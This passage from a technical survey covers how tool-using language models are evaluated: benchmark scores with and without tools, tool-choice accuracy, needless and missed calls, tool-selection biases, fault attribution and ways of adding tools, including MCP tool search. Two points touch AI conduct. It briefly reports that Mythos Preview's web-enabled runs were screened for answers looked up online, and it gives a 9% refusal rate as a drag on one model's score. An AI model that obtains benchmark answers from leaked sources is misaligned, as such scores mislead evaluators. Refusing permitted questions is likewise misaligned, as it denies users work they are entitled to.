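| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13 |

Stronger models gained fewer points from tools, but they also had fewer mistakes to correct. As a share of those mistakes, the gains are fairly similar across models. With 2,500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the tools clearly helped, but the 0.2-point difference between the two Mythos models with tools is negligible.

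The gains may not come from tools alone. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page based on Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview, the version with tools includes web search, page retrieval and code execution. It also condenses the model's working text every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million, which lets the model work on a question for much longer.

A model with web access may also find answers online, where people discuss the exam's questions. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript. If the review confirmed that Mythos Preview had found an answer in such a source, the answer counted as wrong.

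Scores from different publications are easy to compare wrongly. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that many rankings exclude tools and that some mix results on the full exam with results on its text-only questions. ToolOrchestra's 37.1%, for example, is a text-only score. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. That is 1.8 points below Mythos 5's score without tools and 7.3 points below its score with tools, so comparing the two models requires knowing which tools GPT-6 Astra had.

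Refusals can also lower a model's score. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an independent test and scored 53%. If refusals were marked wrong, the model correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted.

### Tests that require several tools

Humanity's Last Exam shows how much tools add, but many of its questions need one tool or none. Tests of longer tasks come closer to what HuskyQA was meant to measure. One of these is τ²-Bench, the set of customer-service tasks used to test ToolOrchestra, but it has become too easy for the best models. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) presents a method for generating harder tasks with a wider range of tool sequences. Models with almost perfect scores on τ²-Bench did worse on the new set, τᶜ-Bench.

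Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark tests agents on professional tasks. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports June 2026 APEX-Agents scores of 49.6% ± 3.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.0% ± 4.1 for Claude Fable 5. If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, the 4.6-point difference has a margin of about 5.7 points, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

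A more recent test, TAE-Bench, comes from *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026). It has 191 tasks that combine documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In one, a model audits an expense claim by comparing an amount in a spreadsheet with a photograph of a receipt and the rules in a policy document. In the 148 "routine" tasks, the model follows stated rules or standard methods. The other 43, called "strategy" tasks, require it to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet.

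The design avoids several of the problems with Husky's tests. All 27 models used the same software and the same 27 tools. The tasks supply their own materials, and a program with fixed rules checks the results, so no language model has to judge them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models completed.

| Model | Routine | Strategy | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2 | 65.1 | 86.9 |
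| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2 | 60.5 | 85.9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5 | 65.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2 | 51.2 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8 | 60.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 83.8 | 39.5 | 73.8 |

Current models therefore combine tools reliably when given the procedure, but much less reliably when they have to find one. The ranking on strategy tasks is uncertain because, with only 43 tasks, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-6 Astra's 14-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol amounts to six tasks.

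TAE-Bench has no matched scores without tools, because a model needs tools to open the files. Its scores also don't measure how much work a model did to reach an answer. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, but Liu, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 26 tool calls per task and Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 62.

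## Testing whether the right tool was chosen

A final answer is weak evidence of whether the right tool was chosen. In the zinc question, Husky got a correct result with a tool that its rules advised against, and in the Washington example, a suitable search leads to a wrong answer. The main results that Kim and colleagues report for Husky are final-answer scores, which depend on the expert models, the search engine and the rewriter as well as the selector's choices.

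Good and bad choices can also cancel out in an average score. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 subjects taken from real chat logs, and scored the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without a search tool and 0.85 when it could decide for itself whether to search, which it did 32% of the time. Picking the better option for each subject would have given 0.94, a possible gain that comparing the two averages doesn't reveal.

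### Ways to measure a choice

The test that takes the least work compares each choice with a label from a person or a stronger model, without running the tools. However, using a single label penalises alternatives that are just as good. For instance, if the labels came from GPT-4's inconsistent solutions, a selector that always used math for small sums would lose marks for no good reason.

A fairer label lists every suitable tool. Tool-choice accuracy is then

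steps with a suitable tool selected / all steps.

Developers can find out which tools suit each step by running the step with every tool and checking the outputs. This takes many calls, but it tests the system's actual tools. A weak math expert will fail on steps that a better one could solve, so developers have to repeat the test when they replace an expert.

To find calls that changed nothing, testers can compare results with and without the call. Wu and colleagues ran every question once without the tool and once with a compulsory call, and defined

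utility = score with the tool − score without it.

GPT-OSS-120B's scores were sorted into low, middle and high bands. Requiring the model to search moved 31% of its answers to a higher band, left 58% in the same band and moved 11% to a lower one.

The next table gives four models' scores under each policy, with the share of subjects they searched for in brackets.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
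|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither adapted to the question.

The last column sets too high a standard, because it requires seeing both results before choosing, and it also benefits from chance. Suppose that a model is right 85% of the time with or without a tool, and that its mistakes in the two runs are independent. Picking the better run each time would give

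1 − 0.15² = 98%,

although no rule for choosing in advance could beat 85%. GPT-5.5 ran with a setting that makes its output vary, so some of its gap is probably noise. Averaging several runs of each option would reduce this problem.

### A worked example

The ten steps below are invented. To fill in the third column, a tester would run each step with all four of Husky's tools.

| Step | Label | Tools that work | Selected | Verdict |
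|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the area of Texas | Search | Search | Search | Good |
| 2. Subtract 71,362 from 268,597 | Code | Code, math | Math | Good |
| 3. Name the capital of France | Commonsense | Commonsense, search | Search | Needless call |
| 4. Multiply 48,317 by 90,526 | Code | Code | Math | Missed call |
| 5. Say whether 660 is more than 419.5 | Commonsense | Commonsense, math, code | Code | Needless call |
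| 6. Solve 3x + 5 = 20 | Math | Math, code | Math | Good |
| 7. Find a company's revenue last month | Search | Search | Commonsense | Missed call |
| 8. Count the days between two dates | Code | Code | Code | Good |
| 9. Average a list of 60 decimals | Code | Code | Search | Wrong call |
| 10. Judge whether a film review is favourable | Commonsense | Commonsense | Commonsense | Good |

Only code and search call outside programs. The selector made a needless call if it chose either one when math or commonsense would also have worked. It missed a needed call if it chose math or commonsense when only code or search would have worked.

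| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the label | 4 of 10 steps | 40% |
| Tool-choice accuracy | 7 of 10 steps | 70% |
| Needless calls | 2 of the 5 steps that needed no outside program | 40% |
| Missed calls | 2 of the 5 steps that needed one | 40% |

Agreement with the label is low partly because step 2 counts as an error, while tool-choice accuracy is high partly because the two needless calls count as successes. A selector that always chose code would score 60% on tool-choice accuracy and miss no calls, but it would run a program on all five steps that didn't need one. Testers should also count needless and missed calls separately, because a needless call usually wastes time or money, while a missed one usually prevents a correct answer.

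### Calls that the model did not need

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a tool overuse rate for whole questions:

overuse rate = α × β.

Here α is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool when it has the option. A weak model can have a low overuse rate because it answers few questions correctly without tools. The estimates of β in the table are the published overuse rate divided by the model's accuracy without tools. They are approximate because the two figures come from different experiments in the paper.

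| Test | Model | Right without tools, α (%) | Overuse rate (%) | Estimated β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 66.2 | 80 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 50.6 | 30.3 | 60 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 35.6 | 67 |
| MATH | Mistral 7B | 17.3 | 12.5 | 72 |

On MATH, Mistral's overuse rate was about a third of Llama's, but Mistral was at least as likely as Llama to call a tool on a problem it could solve alone.

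Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned models on solutions in which every step explains why it does or doesn't need a tool. Llama's overuse rate on GSM8K fell to 37.8%. On MATH the rate barely changed, ending at 35.2%, although average calls per problem fell from 1.93 to 0.88. The rate counts a problem with one needless call the same as a problem with five, so it doesn't fall when a model makes fewer needless calls on a problem but still makes at least one.

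Models can also use a tool too little. In one set of tasks, the instructions lack two to four details that a model can get by asking the user. GPT-4o asked only 1.2 times per task on average, while the fine-tuned models asked 3.3 to 3.9 times.

Newer models still make needless tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* classifies a GSM8K problem as simple for a model if the model solves it without tools in at least four of eight attempts, and as complex otherwise. The table shows accuracy without and with tools, and the average number of tool calls per problem.

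| Model | Simple: accuracy (%) | Simple: calls | Complex: accuracy (%) | Complex: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 0.98 | 9.0 → 20.1 | 1.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 → 68.5 | 0.33 |

Gemini called tools about as often on simple problems, which it could nearly always solve without them, as on complex problems, which it usually failed. Tools helped it greatly on the complex problems but lowered its accuracy on the simple ones by 11 points. The method may exaggerate both effects, because it appears to use the same attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. Some problems would then count as simple because of lucky attempts, and the model would do worse on them the next time with or without a tool. Luck probably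 explains little of the 11-point drop, since Gemini's accuracy on the simple problems was close to 100% without tools.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Whether a tool call counts as needless depends on how reliably the model must answer without it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as necessary unless the model answers correctly in all ten attempts without one. Under this strict standard, a model that is right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of being counted as not needing the tool.

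*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* would usually classify a problem as simple if a model solves it 70% of the time, but the stricter standard would, in 97% of cases, classify the same problem as needing a tool.

Cheng and colleagues gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and an optional calculator. "Mismatch" is the sum of missed and needless calls. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows what the mismatch would have been if the model had never called the calculator. All figures are percentages of the problems.

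| Model | Needed and called | Missed call | Needless call | Not needed, not called | Mismatch | Mismatch with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 54.0 | 52.1 |

Three of the four models would have had a lower mismatch if they had never used the calculator. On 817 factual questions with optional search, all four would have had a lower mismatch if they had never searched; their actual mismatch ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. These results show that the models' decisions to call a tool had little to do with what they could do without one. They don't show that never calling is a good policy, because the measure treats a missed call and a needless one as equally bad.

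To find the cause of the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity just before it answers, whether it needed a tool. In the two models they examined this way, most of the mismatches were on questions that the classifier got right, so the information was available inside the model but its behaviour did not follow it. Using the classifier to force or block tool calls reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The arithmetic classifier may partly be detecting the length of a sum rather than a general signal of the model's limits, because long sums look harder than short ones.

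Instructions are a less selective way to reduce unnecessary tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 18 types of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions. Without special instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For each call saved per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, while Llama 3.3 70B lost almost no accuracy.

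Some models did better when asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid request. A test that checks only the model's stated decision would miss this failure.

### When no tool fits

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, includes "irrelevance" questions where none of the available tools is suitable. A model passes if it makes no call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that leading models passed 80.2% of these questions on average, and open models passed 62.5%.

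A model that never called tools would get a perfect score on these questions, so the result means little without a score for questions that do need a call. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) also point out in *When2Call* that the tools are often so unrelated to the question that the mismatch is obvious, and that the test doesn't measure what the model does instead of calling a tool.

One test has 3,652 questions and four possible responses: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that the available tools can't answer the question, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs something like live data or a private database. A language model wrote the questions by altering ones from the Berkeley test, either removing a necessary detail or changing the request so that the tool no longer fitted. One example offers a tool for student records and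 asks for grades. A model that always called a tool would score 35%.

The table shows results for several open models. "Invented tool" is how often the model chose to call a tool on questions that provided none.

| Model | When2Call accuracy (%) | Invented tool (%) | Berkeley: correct calls (%) | Berkeley: irrelevance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1 | 57 | 68.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2 | 23 | 69.3 | 61.1 |
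| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| Minitron 8B, fine-tuned on When2Call examples | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Minitron 8B, trained on pairs of good and bad responses | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Fine-tuning on the new examples made Minitron too cautious, and its score for correct calls fell by 4.7 points. Training it to prefer the right response over a wrong one avoided that drop.

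Ross and colleagues tested closed models on 300 of the questions and used another model to classify the responses. GPT-4o got 61.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo got 64.3% despite scoring only 35.6% on the Berkeley irrelevance questions. The two tests therefore measure different abilities. Husky would have trouble with many of these questions because it has no action for asking the user or declining to answer.

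### Preferences for particular tools

Selectors can also favour some tools for poor reasons. Before training ToolOrchestra's selector, Su and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B as selectors on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and was told to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, and Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 in 73%. Su and colleagues interpret these choices as a bias towards related models in GPT-5 and towards the strongest model in Qwen3-8B.

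These percentages do not prove that the choices were bad. GPT-5 was the strongest model on the list, so calling it may often have been right for such hard questions. Testers would have to give the same questions to the other models to find out.

GPT-5's scores are better evidence of a problem. With only the basic tools, it got 35.1% on the exam. When Su and colleagues added other models to its tools, its score fell to 21.2%, below the 23.4% it got with no tools. Its scores on FRAMES and τ²-Bench also fell, by more than 15 points each. With the same additions, Claude Opus 4.1's exam score rose from 19.8% to 34.6%.

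GPT-5 made 5.6 calls per task to GPT-5-mini and 2.7 to GPT-5, while Claude made 0.2 calls to GPT-5-mini and 6.2 to GPT-5. Su and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower scores to its reliance on GPT-5-mini. Its cost per question also fell, from 30.2 to 17.8 cents, so it may have given too much weight to saving money. Rerunning GPT-5 without GPT-5-mini on the list would test both explanations.

Preferences are easier to measure when the tools are interchangeable. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five online services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every service came first once. If Pᵢ is the share of requests that go to service i out of K services, the bias is

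½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

The bias score is 0 if the model splits its choices evenly among the services, and 0.8 if it always chooses the same one out of five. A second bias score is calculated in the same way for positions on the list, and the two scores are averaged.

A model that always chose the same service would have an average bias of 0.4, because the rotation would make its position bias 0. A model that always chose the first item on the list would also average 0.4. The seven models tested averaged between 0.25 and 0.38, so some were nearly as biased as a model that follows either rule. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest selecting the relevant tools and then picking one at random. Picking at random makes sense only if the tools are equally good, and Husky's code and math tools are not equally good at long multiplication.

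*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined what causes such preferences. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that uses it sees each tool's name, description and parameters (the labelled inputs the tool accepts). The researchers gave five models sets of tools that did the same job and differed in only one of these details.

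The parameters affected the models' choices most. When two email tools were identical except that one called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose the "recipient_id" tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the field was called "receiver", they chose that tool 35% to 51% of the time. The models had some reason to avoid "recipient_id", since it may suggest an account number rather than an email address. They also called tools more often when the descriptions explained the parameters. When only the tools' names differed, the models often chose whichever tool came first.

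To separate these effects from list order, Li, Qiao and Gao fitted a model in which the probability of choosing tool i is proportional to

exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the feature in question and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that feature, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for the name of the server that provides the tool. With two tools and no effect of position, these correspond to choosing the favoured tool 98% and 81% of the time.

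The preferences no longer determined the choice when the tools differed in what they could do. When a request asked to copy in another recipient and only one tool could do so, all five models chose that tool, even when it was second on the list. Such biases therefore matter most when several tools can do the step, as with code and math in Husky. The experiments also turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, which may have increased the influence of superficial details. Testers can control for order by rotating the list, which takes four runs per step when there are four tools.

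### Finding which part failed

Once a tester knows that an answer is wrong, the next task is to find the part of the system responsible. One method is to replace a single part's output with a correct one and let the rest of the system continue as usual. For a search or code step in Husky, there are five parts to try:

| Part | Replacement | Error that it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | A correct step, in words | The selector asked for the wrong thing |
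| Tool choice | A tool that works for the step | The selector sent the step to the wrong tool |
| Tool input | A correct query or program | The expert model wrote a bad input |
| Execution | A correct raw result | The search engine or interpreter returned something wrong |
| Rewriting | A correct sentence | The rewriter misreported the result |

A math or commonsense step has no separate input, execution or rewriting.

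Fixing an answer does not always show where the error began. In the Washington example, changing the step to "Find the area of Washington State" would probably fix the answer, but so would a better query or a correct search result. The tester should therefore also go through the parts in order and check whether each one handled its input correctly. The earliest error here is the ambiguous step, so the fault lies in the decomposition. Search was already the right tool, so replacing it would not help.

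Switching tools can also hide an error in how the first tool was used. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a model wrote a program to round up 45 / 33.8 × 5 but did not import Python's rounding function. It received an error message and ran the same program again. Giving the step to a math expert could produce the correct answer, 7, but code was a suitable choice and the fault was in the program.

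Some questions contain two errors, so no single replacement fixes them. If a query finds the wrong page and the rewriter would also have misread the right one, correcting either part alone leaves the answer wrong. Testers can deal with this by adding correct parts one after another. The figures below are invented, for a test of 100 questions:

| Parts replaced with correct ones | Right answers |
|---|---|
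| None | 40 |
| Decomposition | 58 |
| Decomposition and tool choice | 62 |
| Decomposition, tool choice and tool input | 76 |
| All except rewriting | 91 |
| All five | 97 |

In this system, correct tool choices add only 4 right answers, while correct steps add 18, so the developer should work on decomposition first. The last three failures must have another cause, such as a mistake in the finish action or a wrong reference answer. The gain from each part can depend on the order of the replacements, so more than one order is worth trying.

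The tester also needs to rerun the failed questions without replacing anything. Commonsense outputs and search results can vary between runs, so some failures will disappear without any repair. If 5 of the 60 failed questions succeed on a second run, a replacement that fixes 6 is barely better than rerunning them.

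## Adding and replacing tools after training

Developers often want to change a system's tools after training its selector. How much work this takes depends on how the selector names a tool. It can write a special token learned in training, write a token that developers add to an already trained model, or pick a name from a written list.

Suppose a developer wants to give Husky a calendar tool, which takes a range of dates and returns the user's appointments. Husky's four existing tools cannot access these appointments. To answer "How many hours of meetings do I have next week?", Husky would look up the appointments with the new tool and then add their lengths with code.

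### Trained tokens

In Husky, a developer can replace the expert behind an existing token without changing the selector, as Kim and colleagues did when they tried three math experts. The new expert only has to accept the same input and return the same kind of output. But the selector still chooses tools as it was trained to, so it would keep sending long multiplications to code even if a new math expert could do them reliably.

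Adding a tool that needs a new token, such as a calendar, takes more work because the selector has no examples of when to write that token. The developer has to rewrite the teacher model's instructions and collect trajectories that use the calendar, along with some for questions that look like calendar questions but need another tool. For example, Husky's rules assign anything involving dates to code. Code should still count the days between two dates in 1916, but counting the days until the user's next dentist appointment should start with the calendar.

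The developer then retrains the selector, preferably on the old and new examples together. Retraining changes all of the selector's weights and can worsen choices that were already good, just as fine-tuning on When2Call's examples made a model worse at making correct calls. Kim and colleagues write that their experiments "hint" that Husky could take on more actions and experts without losing performance, but they report no test with an added tool.

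### Learned embeddings

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. It also stores a list of the same length, called an embedding, for every token that it can write. Multiplying h by a token's embedding gives that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, added one embedding for each tool:

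p(next token | text so far) = softmax([W; V] h),

where W holds the embeddings of ordinary tokens and V holds those of the tools. Training changes only V. When the model writes a tool's token, the software gives it a separate prompt with examples of that tool alone, and the model writes the input.

Adding a calendar this way means training one new embedding, a few thousand numbers. If the calendar gets a probability of c at some point in the text, the probability of every other token is multiplied by 1 − c. For example, if code had 60% and math 30%, giving the calendar 20% lowers them to 48% and 24%, so code is still twice as likely as math. For a given text, the new tool can therefore be chosen where the model would have used an old one, but it can't change which of the old tools the model prefers.

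Hao and colleagues compared the training time and hardware with those of LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. On math problems with 13 available operations, training the embeddings took 2 minutes on one consumer graphics card, while LoRA took 40 minutes on eight A100s. LoRA was slightly more accurate on one-step problems, at 62% against 55%, a difference of about five of the 68 questions.

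The embedding still needs examples. In a test with 30 database lookups as tools, accuracy was 56% with 10 real examples per tool, 90% with 20 and 95% with 40. With 40 examples written by ChatGPT, it was only 52%. This is a problem for a new calendar tool, which has no real examples because nobody has used it yet.

Models can learn from examples what a tool's description leaves out. In a simulated household, the "sit" command means "sit on" and does not work on a desk. Models given the list of commands and a few sample plans tried to sit on the desk, while ToolkenGPT, which had been trained on 247 tasks, chose the chair. It completed 68% of the 50 test tasks, compared with 38% for the best alternative.

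*ToolWeaver* (2026) argues that giving each tool its own token increases memory use and delay when there are many tools, and makes it hard for a model to reason about how tools relate. For example, two calendar services would start with unrelated embeddings even if they did the same job. Adding a token for each tool also requires access to the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't give.

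### Written descriptions

ToolOrchestra's selector, like current commercial models, reads a list of tool descriptions each time it runs. A developer can therefore add a calendar tool by adding its description to the list, without further training.

The quality of the entry then matters a lot. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, adding sample calls to the entries raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. A sample call for the calendar would show whether to write a date as "2026-12-05" or "Dec 5".

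A description of a tool's output can matter just as much. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) had three open models write programs that called tools in a simulated workplace. Without notes on what each tool returns, Gemma-4-26B's success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron-3-Nano's fell from 55.5% to 16.0%, while Qwen3.8-27B's barely changed. Rai wrote the notes by hand, so the result supports giving models this information but doesn't show how best to produce it.

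Adding a tool also adds its description to the selector's input, which can change any choice, including one between two old tools. The biases described in the previous section, such as a preference for certain parameter names, apply here too.

The table compares the work of adding the calendar under each method. All three also need software that connects the selector to the calendar.

| Task | Trained token | Learned embedding | Written description |
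|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Teacher's instructions and worked examples; selector's rules; prompt for turning appointments into a sentence | Examples of calendar calls; prompt for writing the input | Name, purpose, inputs, output format and sample calls |
| Train | Selector, on old and new examples; perhaps an expert that writes calendar requests | The new embedding | Nothing |
| Retest | Every tool, because the selector's weights have changed | Whether the calendar takes steps from other tools, and whether its inputs are correct | Every tool, because the selector's input has changed |
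| Replace the calendar later | Change the connection, and the expert if the input format differs | Change the connection, and the input prompt if the format differs | Change the connection, and the description if it no longer fits |

### ToolOrchestra with unfamiliar models

A selector that reads tool descriptions may still ignore them. If GPT-5 were available in every training task, the selector could learn to call it regardless of its description. Su and colleagues therefore gave each training task a random subset of the tools, so the selector had to choose from whichever ones were listed. They also varied the prices, using those of ten providers, so that it could not memorize which models were cheap. They did not report results for a selector trained on a fixed list, so the effect of these measures is unknown.

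Testing with an eleventh provider's prices changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. This was a mild test, because the new prices lowered the untrained selector's average cost by less than 1%.

A harder test replaced the models on the list with others, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeekMath, but kept search and Python. The results are below, with costs in cents per question.

| Selector | Models available as tools | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost |
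|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained selector | Familiar | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| Trained selector | New | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | New | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5 | None | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

With the new models, the trained selector had the best scores of the seven compared, but it lost 15.1 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 31.4 on τ²-Bench.

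Weaker tools probably explain most of this drop. GPT-5 was the strongest of the familiar models, and Claude Opus 4.1 was probably the strongest of the new ones. When each worked alone with basic tools, Claude scored 15.3 points lower than GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam and 31.7 points lower on τ²-Bench. The selector's scores fell by almost exactly the same amounts. It was 2.0 to 2.5 points ahead of GPT-5 with the familiar models, and 2.2 to 10.3 points ahead of Claude with the new ones.

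The comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B also suggests that the training carried over to new models. The trained selector's lead grew on all three tests, most of all on FRAMES, where it rose from 7.4 points to 38.9. But its savings over the untrained selector fell from two thirds with familiar models to 8% with new ones, possibly because the new list had fewer cheap models that were good enough.

A more direct test would use new models that are as strong as the old ones. One of the new models in this test, Gemma-3-27B, had already written search queries during training, so it was not entirely new. All of the new models also did familiar kinds of work, such as writing code or solving math problems. The test is therefore better evidence about replacing an expert than about adding a new kind of tool, like a calendar.

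### From 16,000 interfaces to the Model Context Protocol

ToolLLM, a 2023 project by Qin and colleagues, trained models to use more than 16,000 real-world interfaces. Lists of this size are still difficult. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools. It measured F1, which combines the share of needed tools that were selected with the share of selected tools that were needed. Every method's F1 fell as the library grew. For a simple search over tool descriptions, F1 fell from 0.50 with 4,000 tools to 0.42 with 8,000.

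The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has since made long lists of tools common. Under MCP, a calendar company can publish its tools through a program called a server. Any application that supports the protocol can fetch the server's list of tools, pass it to a model and send the model's requests back to the server. Developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pair of application and service. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) provides test questions for about 2,800 tools on 308 servers.

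Tool descriptions take up space in a model's input. In an example from Anthropic, 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the descriptions from more than 200 servers at PayPal came to 140,200 tokens, which would fill 70% of a 200,000-token input limit.

### How list length affects the choice

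Long lists also make it harder to pick the right tool. Laddha and colleagues gave three small models the same 500 questions with lists of different lengths, each containing one correct tool. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on customer-service tasks with 46, 91 and 128 tools. The table shows how often the models chose correctly from the full list.

| Test | Model | Correct choices (%) by number of tools |
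|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 tools: 97.8; 50: 91.9; 100: 88.6 |
| Laddha and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 tools: 98.4; 100: 88.2; 500: 87.4; 2,000: 65 |
| Kher and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 46 tools: 63.8; 91: 60.2; 128: 57.2 |
| Kher and colleagues | Grok-4-20-reasoning | 46 tools: 62.6; 91: 60.5; 128: 59.8 |

The results for the older models are clearer evidence because only the wrong options changed. In Kher and colleagues' test, the larger lists came with different tasks, so some of the decline may reflect harder steps. Scores in that test are also low partly because a call usually counts as correct only if it comes next in one recorded solution, even where another order would work.

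*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) has a similar problem. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy dropped sharply on tasks with many available tools, but those tasks were also harder when the model had no MCP tools.

The number of tools at which accuracy drops depends on the model and on how similar the tools are. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers, says that Claude's choices get significantly worse beyond 30 to 50 tools. In a small test by Rai, a model solved nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but none with 2,000, because the tool descriptions exceeded its input limit.

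### Searching for tools first

A common solution is to search the tool descriptions and show the model only the best matches. Anthropic's version gives Claude a search tool and loads the three to five tools that seem relevant. In its example, this reduced the input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In internal tests with large libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Search is now on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, according to its guide *tool search*.

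Search adds another way to fail, because the model can't choose a tool that it doesn't see:

accuracy = share of questions where the right tool appears × share of those where the model picks it.

Laddha and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the top ten search results from a set of 2,000 tools. When the search compared meanings, the results included the right tool 87.6% of the time, and Gemini's final accuracy was 76%, compared with 65% when it was given all 2,000 tools. When the search matched keywords, the results included the right tool only 61.1% of the time, and accuracy fell to 59%. With the meaning-based search, Gemini picked the right tool about 87% of the times it appeared. At that rate, the results must include the right tool about 75% of the time to match the accuracy of the full list.

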